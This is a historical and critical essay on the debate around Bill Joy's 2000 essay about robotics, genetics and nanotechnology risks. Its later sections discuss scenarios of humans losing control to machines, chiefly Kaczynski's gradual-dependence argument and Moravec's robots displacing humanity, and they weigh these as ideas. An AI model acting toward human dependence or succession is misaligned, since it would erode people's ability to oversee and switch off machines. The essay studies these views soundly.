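# How techno-optimists answered Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us"

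## Californian techno-culture before April 2000

"Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" is an essay by the American computer scientist Bill Joy, published in the April 2000 issue of *Wired* magazine. Joy, a founder and the chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (the building of machines and materials molecule by molecule) could end humanity, and that scientists should give up some of the research behind them. Many of the people who answered came from Joy's own milieu, including Stewart Brand, founder of the *Whole Earth Catalog*; Kevin Kelly, the first executive editor of *Wired*; the inventor Ray Kurzweil; and the physicist Freeman Dyson. They are usually called "techno-optimists", though their replies differed a good deal.

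### From the Whole Earth Catalog to Wired

In the winter of 1964, students marching for free speech at Berkeley hung punched computer cards around their necks. To them, the computer stood for a bureaucracy that treated people as data. Thirty years later, writers in the same part of California presented computers as a route to personal freedom and community. Fred Turner's *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* explains much of this reversal through Stewart Brand and the people he brought together.

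Brand graduated from Stanford, spent the early 1960s among artists in San Francisco and New York, and started the *Whole Earth Catalog* in 1968. Its first readers were the tens of thousands of young Americans then leaving the cities to set up communes. The catalog offered them deerskin jackets and geodesic domes alongside Hewlett-Packard calculators and the writings of Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Turner calls these readers the New Communalists and distinguishes them from the radicals who organized parties and marched against the Vietnam War. The New Communalists had given up on politics and expected society to change through altered consciousness and small-scale technology, which for them included calculators as well as axes.

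Brand kept introducing people who would not otherwise have met. In 1985 he gathered many of them on the WELL, an early online discussion service. Shortly afterwards he helped start the Global Business Network (GBN), a consultancy that sold companies scenarios of the future. Its other founders included Peter Schwartz and Napier Collyns, who had done similar work in Shell's planning group. The Irish Times' *What is GBN?* lists Kelly, the musician Brian Eno, the novelists William Gibson and Bruce Sterling, and the nanotechnologist Eric Drexler among GBN's members. By 1998, GBN had 61 multinational clients, including IBM, AT&T and Xerox, according to *The Clock of the Long Now*, an interview with Brand.

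Reporting on this world overlapped with working for it. Whole Earth Redux's *Access to Cool* describes one case in which GBN paid the $5,500 travel budget for a Whole Earth report on teenagers around the world, then had the raw material adapted for its business clients. The magazine disclosed the arrangement to its readers. Turner sees a general pattern in which Brand and his colleagues made their names as journalists by building the communities they reported on.

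Kelly rose through the same institutions. According to Edge's *Kevin Kelly*, he edited the *Whole Earth Review*, the catalog's successor, from 1984 to 1990, helped organize the first Hackers' Conference in 1984, and helped launch the WELL. He co-founded *Wired* in 1993 and was its executive editor until 1999, so he had left that post by the time Joy's essay came out.

At *Wired*, Kelly featured members of the WELL and GBN alongside Bill Gates, the libertarian writer George Gilder and the Republican politician Newt Gingrich. He also gave the magazine something close to a philosophy, which held that the world consists of interlocking information systems and that these were wearing away the bureaucracies of the industrial age. In a passage from *Out of Control* (1994) that Elon University includes in its collection of predictions, he wrote that a "global mind" would emerge from networks of people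 and machines, and that its thoughts and actions would be "out of our control and beyond our understanding". He expected a new spiritualism to follow. Joy later started from a similar picture of technology escaping human control, but found it frightening.

Some members of the network were already uneasy about the speed of change. In 1994 the computer designer Danny Hillis began an email conversation with friends about a mechanical clock that would run for 10,000 years. *Wired* published Hillis's essay on the idea in 1995, and in 1996 Brand incorporated a non-profit to build the clock. The non-profit became the Long Now Foundation, whose board included Hillis, Kelly, Schwartz, Eno and the technology analyst Esther Dyson. The foundation says it completed its first prototype in the last moments of 1999.

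Brand's explanation of the project contrasts with the confident tone of *Wired*. He said in 1998 that technology was accelerating so fast that many kinds of forecasting had become impossible: "The future of the Web in ten months is a challenge." He thought that people who cannot see ahead stop feeling responsible for the future, and the clock was supposed to restore that feeling. Brand was worrying about the pace of technology well before Joy's essay appeared, though the project was hardly a call to slow research down.

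### What these people shared

The best-known attempt to name the common outlook was *The Californian Ideology* (1995), by Barbrook and Cameron, media theorists in Britain who were hostile to it. They described a "loose alliance of writers, hackers, capitalists and artists" on the West Coast who had combined the bohemianism of San Francisco with the business ambitions of Silicon Valley. They found two versions of the ideology. Writers such as Howard Rheingold, a WELL regular, hoped for an "electronic agora" in which online communities would outgrow corporations and governments. Gingrich and his advisers hoped for an "electronic marketplace" of free entrepreneurs. According to Barbrook and Cameron, both groups disliked the state and believed in technological determinism, the idea that technology follows its own course and society has to adapt.

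"The Californian Ideology" cites Kevin Kelly as an example of technological determinism because it reads his *Out of Control* as treating the invisible hand of the market and Darwinian evolution as the same thing. This belief bears directly on Joy's proposal, since anyone who holds it will see a ban on a line of research as a futile attempt by a government to resist something like a law of nature.

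Barbrook and Cameron counter the dislike of the state with the history of the industry. A British government grant of £17,470 paid for the development of Charles Babbage's Difference Engine in the nineteenth century. IBM built its first programmable digital computer at the request of the US Defense Department during the Korean War. For its first twenty years the Internet depended almost entirely on federal money, and unpaid hobbyists wrote many of its key programs. This history is the strongest part of the essay. According to the publisher's summary of *The Internet Revolution*, a later reissue, Silicon Valley's promoters called the two men "looney lefties". Hepp, Schmitz and Schneider (2023) note in *Afterlives of the Californian Ideology* that critics of the technology industry have used the phrase "Californian Ideology" for almost thirty years.

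Turner's history supports much of Barbrook and Cameron's description but disputes their explanation. They argued that the state crushed or bought off the radicals of the 1960s, whose heirs then made peace with the market. Turner replies that the communal wing of the counterculture had never opposed technology or business. It had adopted cybernetics and the collaborative working style of military research laboratories while the communes were still being built. On this account, Gingrich's appearance on the cover of *Wired* betrayed none of its principles. Turner is more convincing about Brand, whose catalog included calculators and Wiener's work from early on. But Turner was studying one network, while Barbrook and Cameron were generalizing about a whole coast. Neither account gives much reason to expect the people it describes to agree on a question as specific as whether to stop research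 on self-copying machines.

### Nanotechnologists and Extropians

A group that overlapped with the Whole Earth network had been discussing self-copying machines since the 1980s. Eric Drexler set out the idea in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, and in the same year he and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute to prepare society for nanotechnology. A Foresight Institute newsletter (1988) lists Brand and the artificial-intelligence pioneer Marvin Minsky on the institute's board of advisers. GBN co-sponsored the institute's first conference, held in Palo Alto in October 1989.

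Foresight Institute's *1989*, a short history of that meeting, puts the attendance at 150 and names several people who reappear in the debate of 2000. Joy, then vice president of research and development at Sun, asked the room what anyone could do with a trillion processors, and admitted he had trouble imagining it. Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist who had helped invent public-key cryptography, spoke on how to control self-replicating systems. The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz argued for keeping research open. Joy later recalled telling a nanotechnology conference that year that scientists could not simply do their science and ignore the ethics. Physicists then persuaded him that nanotechnology might not work, or not soon, and he went back to software.

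The institute's standing rose during the 1990s. MIT Technology Review's *Moses of the Nanoworld* (1999) reports that the Nobel laureate Steven Chu was the keynote speaker at the institute's November 1998 conference, after Drexler had struggled for years to win the respect of mainstream researchers. Brand's circle also included skeptics. In 1990 the Whole Earth Review printed a critique that referred to a "cult of Nanotechnology".

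The Extropians were more radical. They were transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, and they favoured unlimited self-improvement. In 2000 they met mainly on a busy email list. Barbrook and Cameron called them a cult, too, and wrote that they fantasized about abandoning the "wetware" of the human body to become living machines. The description was hostile, but Extropians did want to move human minds into better hardware, and they were not alone. Hillis, who was not a fringe figure, told Kurzweil, "if I can be 200 with a body of silicon, I'll take it."

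### Moore's law, replicators and gray goo

The debate leans on a few technical ideas, all of which involve repeated doubling.

Moore's law is the observation, first made by the chip engineer Gordon Moore in 1965, that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every one and a half to two years. Computing power for a given price has risen along with it. Until 1999 Joy expected the trend to run into physical limits around 2010. Colleagues then told him that single molecules might replace silicon transistors, and he came to think the trend could last another thirty years. At one doubling every eighteen months, computing power would double twenty times in that period, making computers in 2030 about a million times as powerful as those of 2000.

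Self-replication is the ability of an organism or machine to make working copies of itself, as bacteria do. Drexler proposed that engineers could build self-replicating machines using what he called an assembler, a molecule-sized device that could put together almost any chemically stable structure, one molecule at a time. An assembler with the right instructions, raw materials and energy could build another assembler.

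Drexler also estimated how fast replicators might multiply. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a later survey by Robert Freitas and Merkle, quotes his calculation. He put the parts of a replicator at under 150 million atoms and raised the figure to a billion to be safe. A machine that places a million atoms per second would then need a thousand seconds, or about seventeen minutes, to copy itself. If every copy also copied itself, one replicator would become about 68 billion after 36 doublings in ten hours, the figure that the home-computing magazine Compute! published in 1987. After a couple of days, the magazine added, they would outweigh the solar system. No real population could get that far, since growth stops when the material or the energy runs out, but the worry is about what the replicators would use up before then.

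Gray goo is the name for the worst case, in which replicators that can feed on living matter escape control and turn the biosphere into more of themselves. Drexler warned in 1986 that tough artificial "bacteria" could "replicate swiftly, and reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". Despite the name, the replicators need not be gray or sticky. In 1999 nobody had built an assembler, and chemists disagreed about whether anyone could.

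### Two forecasts from 1999

Two books used Moore's law to make predictions about the human species. One was *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) by Kurzweil, who had built the first reading machine for the blind. He treated Moore's law as one instance of a wider acceleration in technology, and expected a personal computer to match the raw processing power of a human brain by about 2020. He predicted that people would gradually merge with their machines, first through implants and later by copying their minds into hardware. By the end of the twenty-first century, he thought, no clear line would divide humans from computers. Joy thought this was a utopian vision that understated the dangers. Yet Kurzweil gave humanity only "a better than even chance of making it through", and remarked that people had always accused him of being an optimist.

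Hans Moravec's *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind* gave humans a smaller role in the future. Moravec, who had helped found the large robotics programme at Carnegie Mellon University, expected robots to reach human intelligence by about 2040. The passage that most struck Joy compares what would follow to the meeting of North and South American mammals after the isthmus of Panama rose. The northern animals, which had slightly better metabolisms and nervous systems, eliminated nearly all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years.

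Moravec thought that in a completely free market, robot-run industries would compete for matter, energy and space until their prices rose beyond human reach. People would then be unable to afford the necessities of life, even if no robot was hostile to them. He thought governments could tax the robot industries and use the proceeds to support people, "perhaps for a long while", but he expected robots to succeed us in the end. Moravec was a leading enthusiast for robots, yet he made human survival depend on taxation, which does not fit well with the picture of a libertarian creed.

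### The wrong side of the Rockies

"Californian" is a poor fit for Moravec, Kurzweil and Freeman Dyson. Moravec worked in Pittsburgh, and Kurzweil ran his companies from Massachusetts. Dyson, a British-born theoretical physicist who had helped to create the quantum theory of light and matter, had worked in Princeton since the 1950s. He came to these questions through nuclear weapons, whose "glitter" he confessed to having felt, and not through communes or computer chips. His link to the West Coast was largely through family. Esther Dyson is his daughter, and his son George wrote *Darwin Among the Machines*, a history of the idea of machine intelligence, which Joy quotes.

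Joy had left Silicon Valley in 1989 to run a small laboratory for Sun in Aspen, Colorado, but he was still very much an industry insider. As a graduate student at Berkeley in the 1970s, he wrote the text editor vi and much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system. The Pentagon's research agency then paid him to put that system on the Internet. At Sun, he helped design three families of microprocessors and worked on the programming language Java.

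The April issue of *Wired*, which contained Joy's essay, went on sale on 13 March 2000, three days after the technology-heavy Nasdaq index reached its dot-com peak. Markoff (2000), reporting on the essay in the *New York Times* that day, called the industry "customarily optimistic and self-congratulatory" and wrote that its technologists, almost without exception, expected the benefits of new technology to far outweigh the harm. A week earlier, *Fortune* had run a similarly optimistic cover article by Joy himself, titled "Digital Wonders".

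## What Joy argued, and where he was answered

Joy dated his alarm to the autumn of 1998, when he and Kurzweil both spoke at Telecosm, George Gilder's technology conference. Afterwards Joy was in the hotel bar with John Searle, a Berkeley philosopher who studies consciousness. Kurzweil joined them, and he and Searle resumed an argument from the panel they had just shared. Kurzweil said that technology would improve faster and faster and that people would become robots or fuse with them. Searle said this could not happen, because robots could not be conscious. Joy had heard such talk before and thought of it as science fiction, but it troubled him to hear an inventor with Kurzweil's record present it as a near-term possibility. Searle's objection was little comfort, since a machine can do harm without being conscious.

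### The Kaczynski passage

In the bar, Kurzweil gave Joy part of the manuscript of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The passage that troubled Joy most has the heading "The New Luddite Challenge", and the reader learns only on the next page that Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, wrote it. Kaczynski's bombs killed three people over seventeen years and gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist. Joy called Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but admitted that he saw "some merit in the reasoning".

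Kaczynski supposes that computer scientists build machines that do everything better than people. People then either let the machines make their own decisions or keep control of them. In the first case, he expects people to drift into dependence, without the machines seizing power or people deliberately handing it over. People let machines make more and more decisions because the results are better, until the decisions needed to run society are too complex for any human to make. By then, switching the machines off "would amount to suicide". In the second case, a tiny elite controls the large systems and no longer needs anyone else's labour. It might exterminate everybody else, shrink their numbers through propaganda, or keep them fed and occupied like "domestic animals".

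Kurzweil had printed the passage to answer it. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* he concedes that Kaczynski made a compelling case about the damage from industrialization, but he rejects the proposed return to nature because too little nature is left and there are too many people. He concludes, "For better or worse, we're stuck with technology." Joy did not want to return to nature either, but he accepted more of Kaczynski's critique than Kurzweil did and looked for a different solution.

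Joy began trying the passage out on friends and watching their reactions when they learned who had written it. He flew to Los Angeles for dinner with Danny Hillis, whose knowledge of the physical and information sciences he respected above anyone's. Hillis told him that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. In October 1999 Joy gave a short talk on the subject at the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, which the Academy later printed as *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (2000). He expanded the talk into the *Wired* essay. In an interview for The Register's *TechScape* (2005), Kurzweil said that the advance copy and their conversation had led Joy to write the essay, and that the two of them agreed on "both the promise and the peril".

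### The argument in order

Joy's essay takes in his childhood, *Star Trek* and the Manhattan Project, and he never sets the argument out as a list. Put in order, it goes roughly like this:

1. By 2030 computers will be about a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which is enough to make intelligent robots possible.
2. Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, which Joy abbreviates to GNR, can produce things that copy themselves, so one accident or attack can spread out of control.
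3. Individuals and small groups will be able to misuse these technologies with knowledge alone, without rare materials or large facilities.
4. Companies are developing them for profit and in competition with one another, so the pressure is to go faster.
5. Neither defensive shields nor escape into space will save us.
6. The only realistic alternative is therefore relinquishment, which means limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

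The factor of a million assumes that computing power doubles every eighteen months under Moore's law, or twenty times in thirty years, and it depends heavily on that doubling time. If power doubles every two years, thirty years give only fifteen doublings and a factor of about 33,000. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise + Peril*, took Moore's law to mean a quadrupling every two years, which gives thirty doublings and a factor of more than a billion.

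Even the highest of these figures measures hardware, not intelligence. Joy writes that a millionfold gain would be "sufficient to implement the dreams of Kurzweil and Moravec", but he also says that in all his years designing software and microprocessors he never felt he was designing an intelligent machine. He had tried for twenty years to make computers reliable and failed. He takes this as a sign that a robotic future would go badly, but it is at least as good a reason to doubt that the robots would arrive by 2030.

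Joy contrasted self-replicating technology with a bomb, which goes off only once, whereas one robot can become many. He knew about runaway copying from computer networks, where at worst it takes down the network, and he expected it to do far more damage in the physical world. The claim is much better founded for genetics than for nanotechnology or robotics, because genetic engineers already worked with organisms that reproduce, while nobody had built an assembler or a robot that could make another robot. Joy thought the breakthrough to assemblers "quite likely within the next 20 years". He also cited a discovery, discussed by the biologist Stuart Kauffman in *Nature* in 1996, that a peptide of 32 amino acids can catalyse its own synthesis. He took this as a hint that replication might be easier than people supposed, but such a peptide is a long way from a machine that could consume the biosphere.

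Joy's claim about knowledge is the most original part of the essay. Building a nuclear weapon took closely guarded information and materials that were effectively unavailable, and chemical and biological weapons programmes tended to need large-scale activity. Joy feared that the new technologies would remove these obstacles, and he called the result knowledge-enabled mass destruction. He was thinking of Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a molecular biologist, driven insane by the murder of his family, releases a plague in revenge. "We're lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician, not a molecular biologist," he wrote. He also told an interviewer, Casey Walker, that disaster could follow from good intentions as well as bad ones.

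Kurzweil had made almost the same point a year earlier, when he wrote that "the knowledge and equipment in a typical graduate-school biotechnology program" would soon be enough to create self-replicating pathogens. His wording is better than Joy's because it includes the equipment. An inspector can visit even a modest university laboratory, and a supplier can refuse its orders. The historian George Dyson wrote in a letter printed in Wired's *Rants & Raves* (2000) that designing organisms might soon take only a few credit cards and accounts with suppliers. That comes close to Joy's fear, though the designer would still need suppliers. Joy and Kurzweil agreed about this danger enough to write a joint article in the *New York Times* in 2005 criticizing the publication of the 1918 flu genome on the web.

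Joy contrasted the government laboratories that developed the weapons of the twentieth century with the corporations that were developing genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR). "There is no profit in publicizing the dangers," he wrote. Like much of the *Wired* circle, he thought technology could "take on a life of its own". But he thought people could still change course, though they were not yet trying.

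Joy spends little time on the alternatives to relinquishment, though much depends on them. Some people had suggested colonizing the galaxy with self-replicating probes. He replies that most of humanity would be left behind and that the danger would probably follow the colonists. The probes would themselves be self-replicating machines, which supports his case. He argues against shields by citing the failure of Ronald Reagan's plan for a national missile defence, and he warns that Drexler's proposed shield against dangerous replicators might attack the biosphere itself. He says little more about shields against genetics and robotics than that "similar difficulties apply".

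Joy argues by elimination, so his argument works only if he has considered every serious option. He does not discuss letting research continue under safety rules, as biologists had done with gene-splicing since the 1970s, and Freeman Dyson later criticized him for this omission. Joy's claim that knowledge alone is enough to cause a catastrophe also makes relinquishment harder, because giving up research would then protect people only if almost everyone gave it up. Joy saw part of this difficulty. He writes of dangerous ideas, "Once they are out, they are out", which is why he wanted people to act before the discoveries were made.

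### The odds of extinction

Joy quotes two estimates to show how serious the danger is. The philosopher John Leslie puts the risk of human extinction at 30 percent or more, and Kurzweil gives humanity a "better than even chance" of making it through. Neither estimate is specific to GNR.

Leslie's figure covers the next five centuries and a long list of dangers, including nuclear war, the loss of the ozone layer, disease and accidents in high-energy physics. Leslie (1996), in *The end is nigh*, thought gray goo was probably two or three centuries off. He first put the combined risk from all the dangers at about 5 percent, which he called a "guesstimate", then raised it to 40 percent in the same article because of the doomsday argument, an idea of the cosmologist Brandon Carter.

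The population has grown so quickly that, by Leslie's estimate, roughly one in ten of all the humans who have ever lived are alive now. If humanity dies out soon, our place in human history is fairly ordinary. If it lasts for many more centuries, perhaps only one human in 10,000 will have lived when we did, which would make our position very unusual. Leslie thinks we should be reluctant to believe this, and that early extinction is therefore more likely than it first seemed.

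Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows how strong this argument is. A 5 percent risk means odds of 1 to 19. On Leslie's numbers, being alive now is a thousand times more probable if extinction comes soon (one in ten against one in 10,000). Multiplying gives odds of 1,000 to 19, or a probability of about 98 percent. Leslie told Smith (1998), in *John Leslie, The End Of The World*, that he stopped at 30 percent because the universe may well be indeterminist. If the future is still open, there may be no fixed total of humans to compare ourselves with.

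According to Smith, Leslie's 30 percent figure already includes the doomsday argument, and his figure without it was 5 percent. Joy's footnote wrongly says that the risk is substantially higher than 30 percent for anyone who accepts the argument. Five-sixths of the risk Joy quotes therefore depends on a disputed piece of probability theory. Spread evenly over five centuries, a 30 percent risk comes to about 2 percent for the thirty years up to 2030, though the danger need not be spread evenly.

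The Stanford engineer Ronald Bracewell also doubted Leslie's method. In *Apocalypse sooner or later* (Times Higher Education, 1996), he complained that Leslie had catalogued the risks in scholarly detail but ignored the standard actuarial methods for combining them. He wrote that Leslie was telling readers "merely what he feels inclined to say".

Kurzweil gives no calculation. His remark comes at the end of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, after a list of ways in which a civilization might destroy itself, and it concerns any planet entering its "pivotal century of computational growth". In his account, such a civilization might fail to reach the merger of a species with its technology. Joy thought that on this path "our humanity may well be lost", so he could see the end of humanity in an outcome that Kurzweil would count as survival.

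Joy himself later put the probability of a "civilization-changing event" in the double digits, perhaps as high as 50 percent, according to the New York Times' *Proceed With Caution* (2004). This category is much broader than extinction, and he had in mind accidental pandemics as well as terrorism.

### Joy's remedies

Joy's main precedent was the United States' decision to give up biological weapons. As he tells it, the government realized that these weapons would take enormous effort to create but that rogue states and terrorists could then copy them easily, so it stopped developing them without waiting for other countries. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and a similar treaty on chemical weapons in 1993.

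The reasoning applies well to an engineered pathogen. But in 1972 governments were giving up weapons, while Joy was asking people to give up knowledge with large commercial and medical uses. Freeman Dyson also pointed out in The New York Review of Books that the Soviet Union extensively violated the convention until the country collapsed in 1991, though he still thought the world was far better off with the convention.

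Joy expected verification to be difficult. Nuclear inspectors could tell most civilian work from military work, detect bomb tests and measure radioactivity. Inspectors of GNR would lack these advantages, because the same laboratories and skills serve both civilian and military purposes. He therefore called for a system like the one for biological weapons "but on an unprecedented scale", covering online activity as well as physical sites. He expected strong resistance over privacy and trade secrets, and suggested new intellectual property protections to make the openness acceptable. The biological weapons treaty was a poor model, however, because it might be impossible to verify, as Dyson conceded.

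Joy also wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath, and to report colleagues who broke it, even if they suffered for it. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Do no harm,' scientists are told* points out that the Institute for Social Invention, a group in London, had already proposed such an oath. Nobody could expect a Kaczynski to keep it, so its value would lie in colleagues who might notice what he was doing and report it.

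In a later article for the *Washington Post*, Joy turned these ideas into a list of "first steps". Dyson quotes the list, and in summary the steps are:

1. Scientists, technologists and corporate leaders vow to avoid work on actual and potential weapons of mass destruction.
2. An international body examines the dangers and ethics of new technologies in public.
3. Stricter liability makes companies responsible for the consequences of their work, through insurance.
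4. International control applies to knowledge and technologies that have great potential but are too dangerous to sell commercially.
5. Researchers relinquish knowledge and technologies so dangerous that it is better for nobody ever to have them.

This programme is more moderate than the essay's, since someone could accept the first three steps without giving up any field of research. The insurance proposal is surprising because Joy had cited, in a footnote to the essay, an argument by David Forrest that seems to rule it out. Forrest reasoned that no developer could cover the cost of destroying the biosphere, so under strict liability nobody should develop nanotechnology at all. Insurance makes more sense for smaller disasters, and Joy was still recommending it in 2004.

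The last two steps depend on what "we judge" to be too dangerous, and Joy does not say who "we" are. Tom Cantlon, a computer consultant, wrote to *Wired* and asked, "Who gets to decide?"

### Runaway replication and gradual dependence

Joy makes two arguments in his essay and moves between them without saying so. The first is that somebody could release, by accident or on purpose, a pathogen or a nanomachine that multiplies faster than anyone can stop it. The second, which he took from Kaczynski, is that people could come to depend on machines until they can no longer do without them or overrule them. Joy treats Kaczynski's scenario as a case of unintended consequences, like the spread of antibiotic-resistant bacteria. He then argues that the new technologies differ from older ones because they can replicate, and from there on, most of his evidence and nearly all of his remedies concern replication.

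People could come to depend on machines that don't replicate, such as ordinary computers built in factories and sold by companies. This requires only that machines make better decisions than people in one area after another, and that people prefer the better decisions. It could happen without anyone making a mistake or wishing harm, and without any particular moment at which things go wrong.

Kurzweil gave the best evidence for the dependence argument in 1999. He wrote that few people would have noticed if every computer had stopped in 1960, but that if they all stopped in 1999, the electricity would fail, most vehicles would not run, and people could not get money out of the bank. People liked to think they could always pull the plug, he argued, but it was "the computers that have their figurative hands on our plug". Amy Larkin, another of *Wired*'s correspondents, thought that people had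 already given up their air, land and water to the car, a machine with no intelligence.

Depending on something does not by itself mean losing control to it. City dwellers depend completely on farms, but farmers do not rule them. Kaczynski's argument also requires that people will no longer understand the decisions well enough to correct them. He asserts this without showing it, and Joy adds little beyond his general point that complex systems behave in surprising ways.

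A proof that assemblers are impossible would rule out gray goo but would not answer Joy's argument about dependence. Neither would a perfect defence against engineered viruses or a ban on self-copying machines. Inspectors looking for forbidden research would find only useful products that people had chosen to buy. Hillis did address this kind of change when he told Joy that it would be gradual and that people would get used to it. But Kaczynski thought people would lose control in exactly this way, by getting used to each step. Moravec's scenario, in which robot industries price people out of existence, could also happen without gray goo or a plague.

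### Where Joy's critics answered him

The argument began almost at once. On 14 March 2000, the day after the issue went on sale, Max More, a leading Extropian, reported that members of a private *Wired* email list were already discussing the essay, as Clements (2000), in *Re: Luddites are everywhere!*, quotes him. Charles Platt had criticized the magazine for publishing it, and Brand, Howard Rheingold and Paul Saffo had replied. More published his own answer, *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000), on 7 May. By October Joy was giving talks or writing follow-up articles at least once a week, according to Dixon (2000), in *Our Technological Future*. The main occasions were these:

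- **1 April 2000, Stanford University.** Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, organized and moderated a free public symposium called "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" Engelbart (2000), in *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special*, passed on the announcement. It lists Kurzweil, Moravec, Joy and John Holland, the inventor of genetic algorithms, as the main speakers. The panel was to consist of Merkle, Kelly, the radio astronomer Frank Drake and the computer scientist John Koza. Hofstadter had built the event around Kurzweil's and Moravec's books, so its subject was robots more than plagues or gray goo.
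- **June 2000, *Time* magazine.** Brand replied in an essay about the speed of technological change.
- **July 2000, *Wired*.** The magazine printed about ten pages of letters from 85 readers, by the count in *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000), a mailing-list post. The writers included Bruce Sterling, George Dyson, two Nobel laureates and Scott McNealy, the chief executive of Joy's own company.
- **23 October 2000, *Interactive Week*.** Kurzweil published "Promise and Peril", in which he agreed with Joy about the dangers and proposed a narrower form of relinquishment.
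- **January 2001, Davos.** Joy and Freeman Dyson debated the question "Is our technology out of control?" at the annual meeting of the World Economic Forum, before an audience made up mostly of business leaders, foundation presidents and government officials. Dyson was there to argue an extreme libertarian position, at the organizers' request, to make the debate interesting. There was no vote.
- **13 February 2003, *The New York Review of Books*.** Dyson published his account of the Davos debate in a review of *Prey*, Michael Crichton's novel about a swarm of nanorobots that escapes from a laboratory.

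## Whether the feared machines could be built

Kurzweil rejected Joy's remedy, relinquishment, but agreed with him about what engineers would be able to build. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) complained that people often cast him as the optimist to Joy's pessimist, but in public discussions he usually ended up defending Joy against commentators who found the dangers far-fetched. Several of these commentators disliked relinquishment as much as Kurzweil did, so people who agreed in opposing it still disagreed about whether the machines could be built.

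### The linear and exponential views

Kurzweil thought the skeptics, like most people who try to picture the next hundred years, unknowingly assumed that technology would keep advancing at its present speed. He called this the "intuitive linear" view. On the "historical exponential" view, the speed itself keeps rising, so the later years of any period bring far more change than the earlier ones. He thought even well-informed people missed the acceleration because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks almost straight.

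Kurzweil's favourite example was a Nobel Prize-winning biologist who told a meeting at Harvard that nobody would see self-replicating nanotechnology for a hundred years. In remarks printed by Partisan Review (2002), Kurzweil recalled replying that the work would take about a hundred years at the current rate of progress, but that the rate was doubling every ten years, so it would be finished in 25.

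Kurzweil based this reply on what he called the law of accelerating returns. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that each generation of tools helps people make the next, so progress accelerates. When a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also put more resources into it, which raises the growth rate too. Any method eventually reaches its limits, but another then replaces it, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes. Kurzweil saw biological evolution as an earlier stage of the same process.

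His best evidence comes from computing. He plotted the speed per thousand dollars of 49 twentieth-century calculating machines. By his figures, speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. Integrated circuits were the fifth kind of hardware on the curve. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 at the latest and a sixth kind of hardware to continue the trend.

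The law also produced his most quoted number, that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. A simple sum gives this result. If the rate doubles every decade, count the first decade at twice the old rate, the second at four times, and so on up to the tenth, at 1,024 times. Each decade has ten calendar years, so the total is:

10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 10 × 2,046 = 20,460 years

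His answer to the biologist follows from the same method: 100 years of progress at the old rate would take 25 years. The first decade brings 20 years of progress, the second brings 40, and the remaining 40 take five years at eight times the old rate.

The sum is too high because it applies to each whole decade a rate of progress that technology reaches only at the decade's end. If the rate rises smoothly, the century brings about 14,800 years of progress, and the biologist's hundred years of work take about 30 years. Changing the doubling time affects the century's total much more. If the rate doubles every twenty years, the century brings only 20 × (2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32) = 1,240 years of progress, although the biologist's hundred years of work still take only 35. Kurzweil's reply to the biologist therefore depends much less on these assumptions than his figure for the century does.

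A harder problem is that nobody has a unit for measuring a year of progress. Engineers can measure calculations per second per dollar, but Kurzweil's overall rate depends on how quickly "paradigm shifts" follow one another, and someone has to decide which events count. The growth of computing also doesn't show that chemists will learn to build assemblers at the same pace. Kurzweil assumed that the biologist who said "a hundred years" was thinking linearly, but the biologist may have already allowed for acceleration, or may have meant that nobody knows how to do it.

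The historian Michael Bess argues that such growth is unsustainable in practice. In *Appendix L*, a supplement to one of his books, he examines a schedule from Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* in which progress doubles after fourteen years, again after another seven, and so on. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to only 28 years, and progress would become infinite in 2028. Kurzweil had written in 2001 that growth would stay finite, however large, so this objection weakens a loose statement of his theory more than it weakens the sum above. It is still fair to ask what happens when the resources run out, and his law offers only the prediction that a new method will turn up.

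Kurzweil also forecast faster growth in computing power than Joy did. He expected it to quadruple every two years, because chips would hold twice as many transistors and the smaller transistors would run twice as fast. At that rate, the millionfold increase that Joy expected by 2030 would arrive in 2020. Chipmakers could not sustain both trends. Clock speeds levelled off in the mid-2000s, and most later gains came from using more processors at once.

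### Holland, Koza and Moravec at Stanford

The speakers at the Stanford symposium in April 2000 disagreed mainly about dates and about how dangerous self-replicating machines would be, according to Slashdot's *Summary Of Symposium On Spiritual Machines*. Nobody on the panel seemed to think that Moore's law would end or that intelligent machines were impossible. Hofstadter admitted that this was partly because he had invited no serious naysayers.

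In Craig Kaplan's notes in Ceptual Institute's *Robo-Souls* (2000), John Holland argued that the effectiveness of software was nowhere near doubling every eighteen months. He also thought that a lizard faces much more complicated problems than a chess or Go player.

Computers in 2000 still played Go badly. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion in 1997, largely by searching an enormous number of positions, but the same approach to Go produced programs that good amateurs could beat. A Go player typically chooses among about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess, and nobody had found a good way for a program to judge who was ahead in an unfinished game. Faster chips had not been enough for Go, so Holland could reasonably doubt that they would be enough for a lizard, let alone a person.

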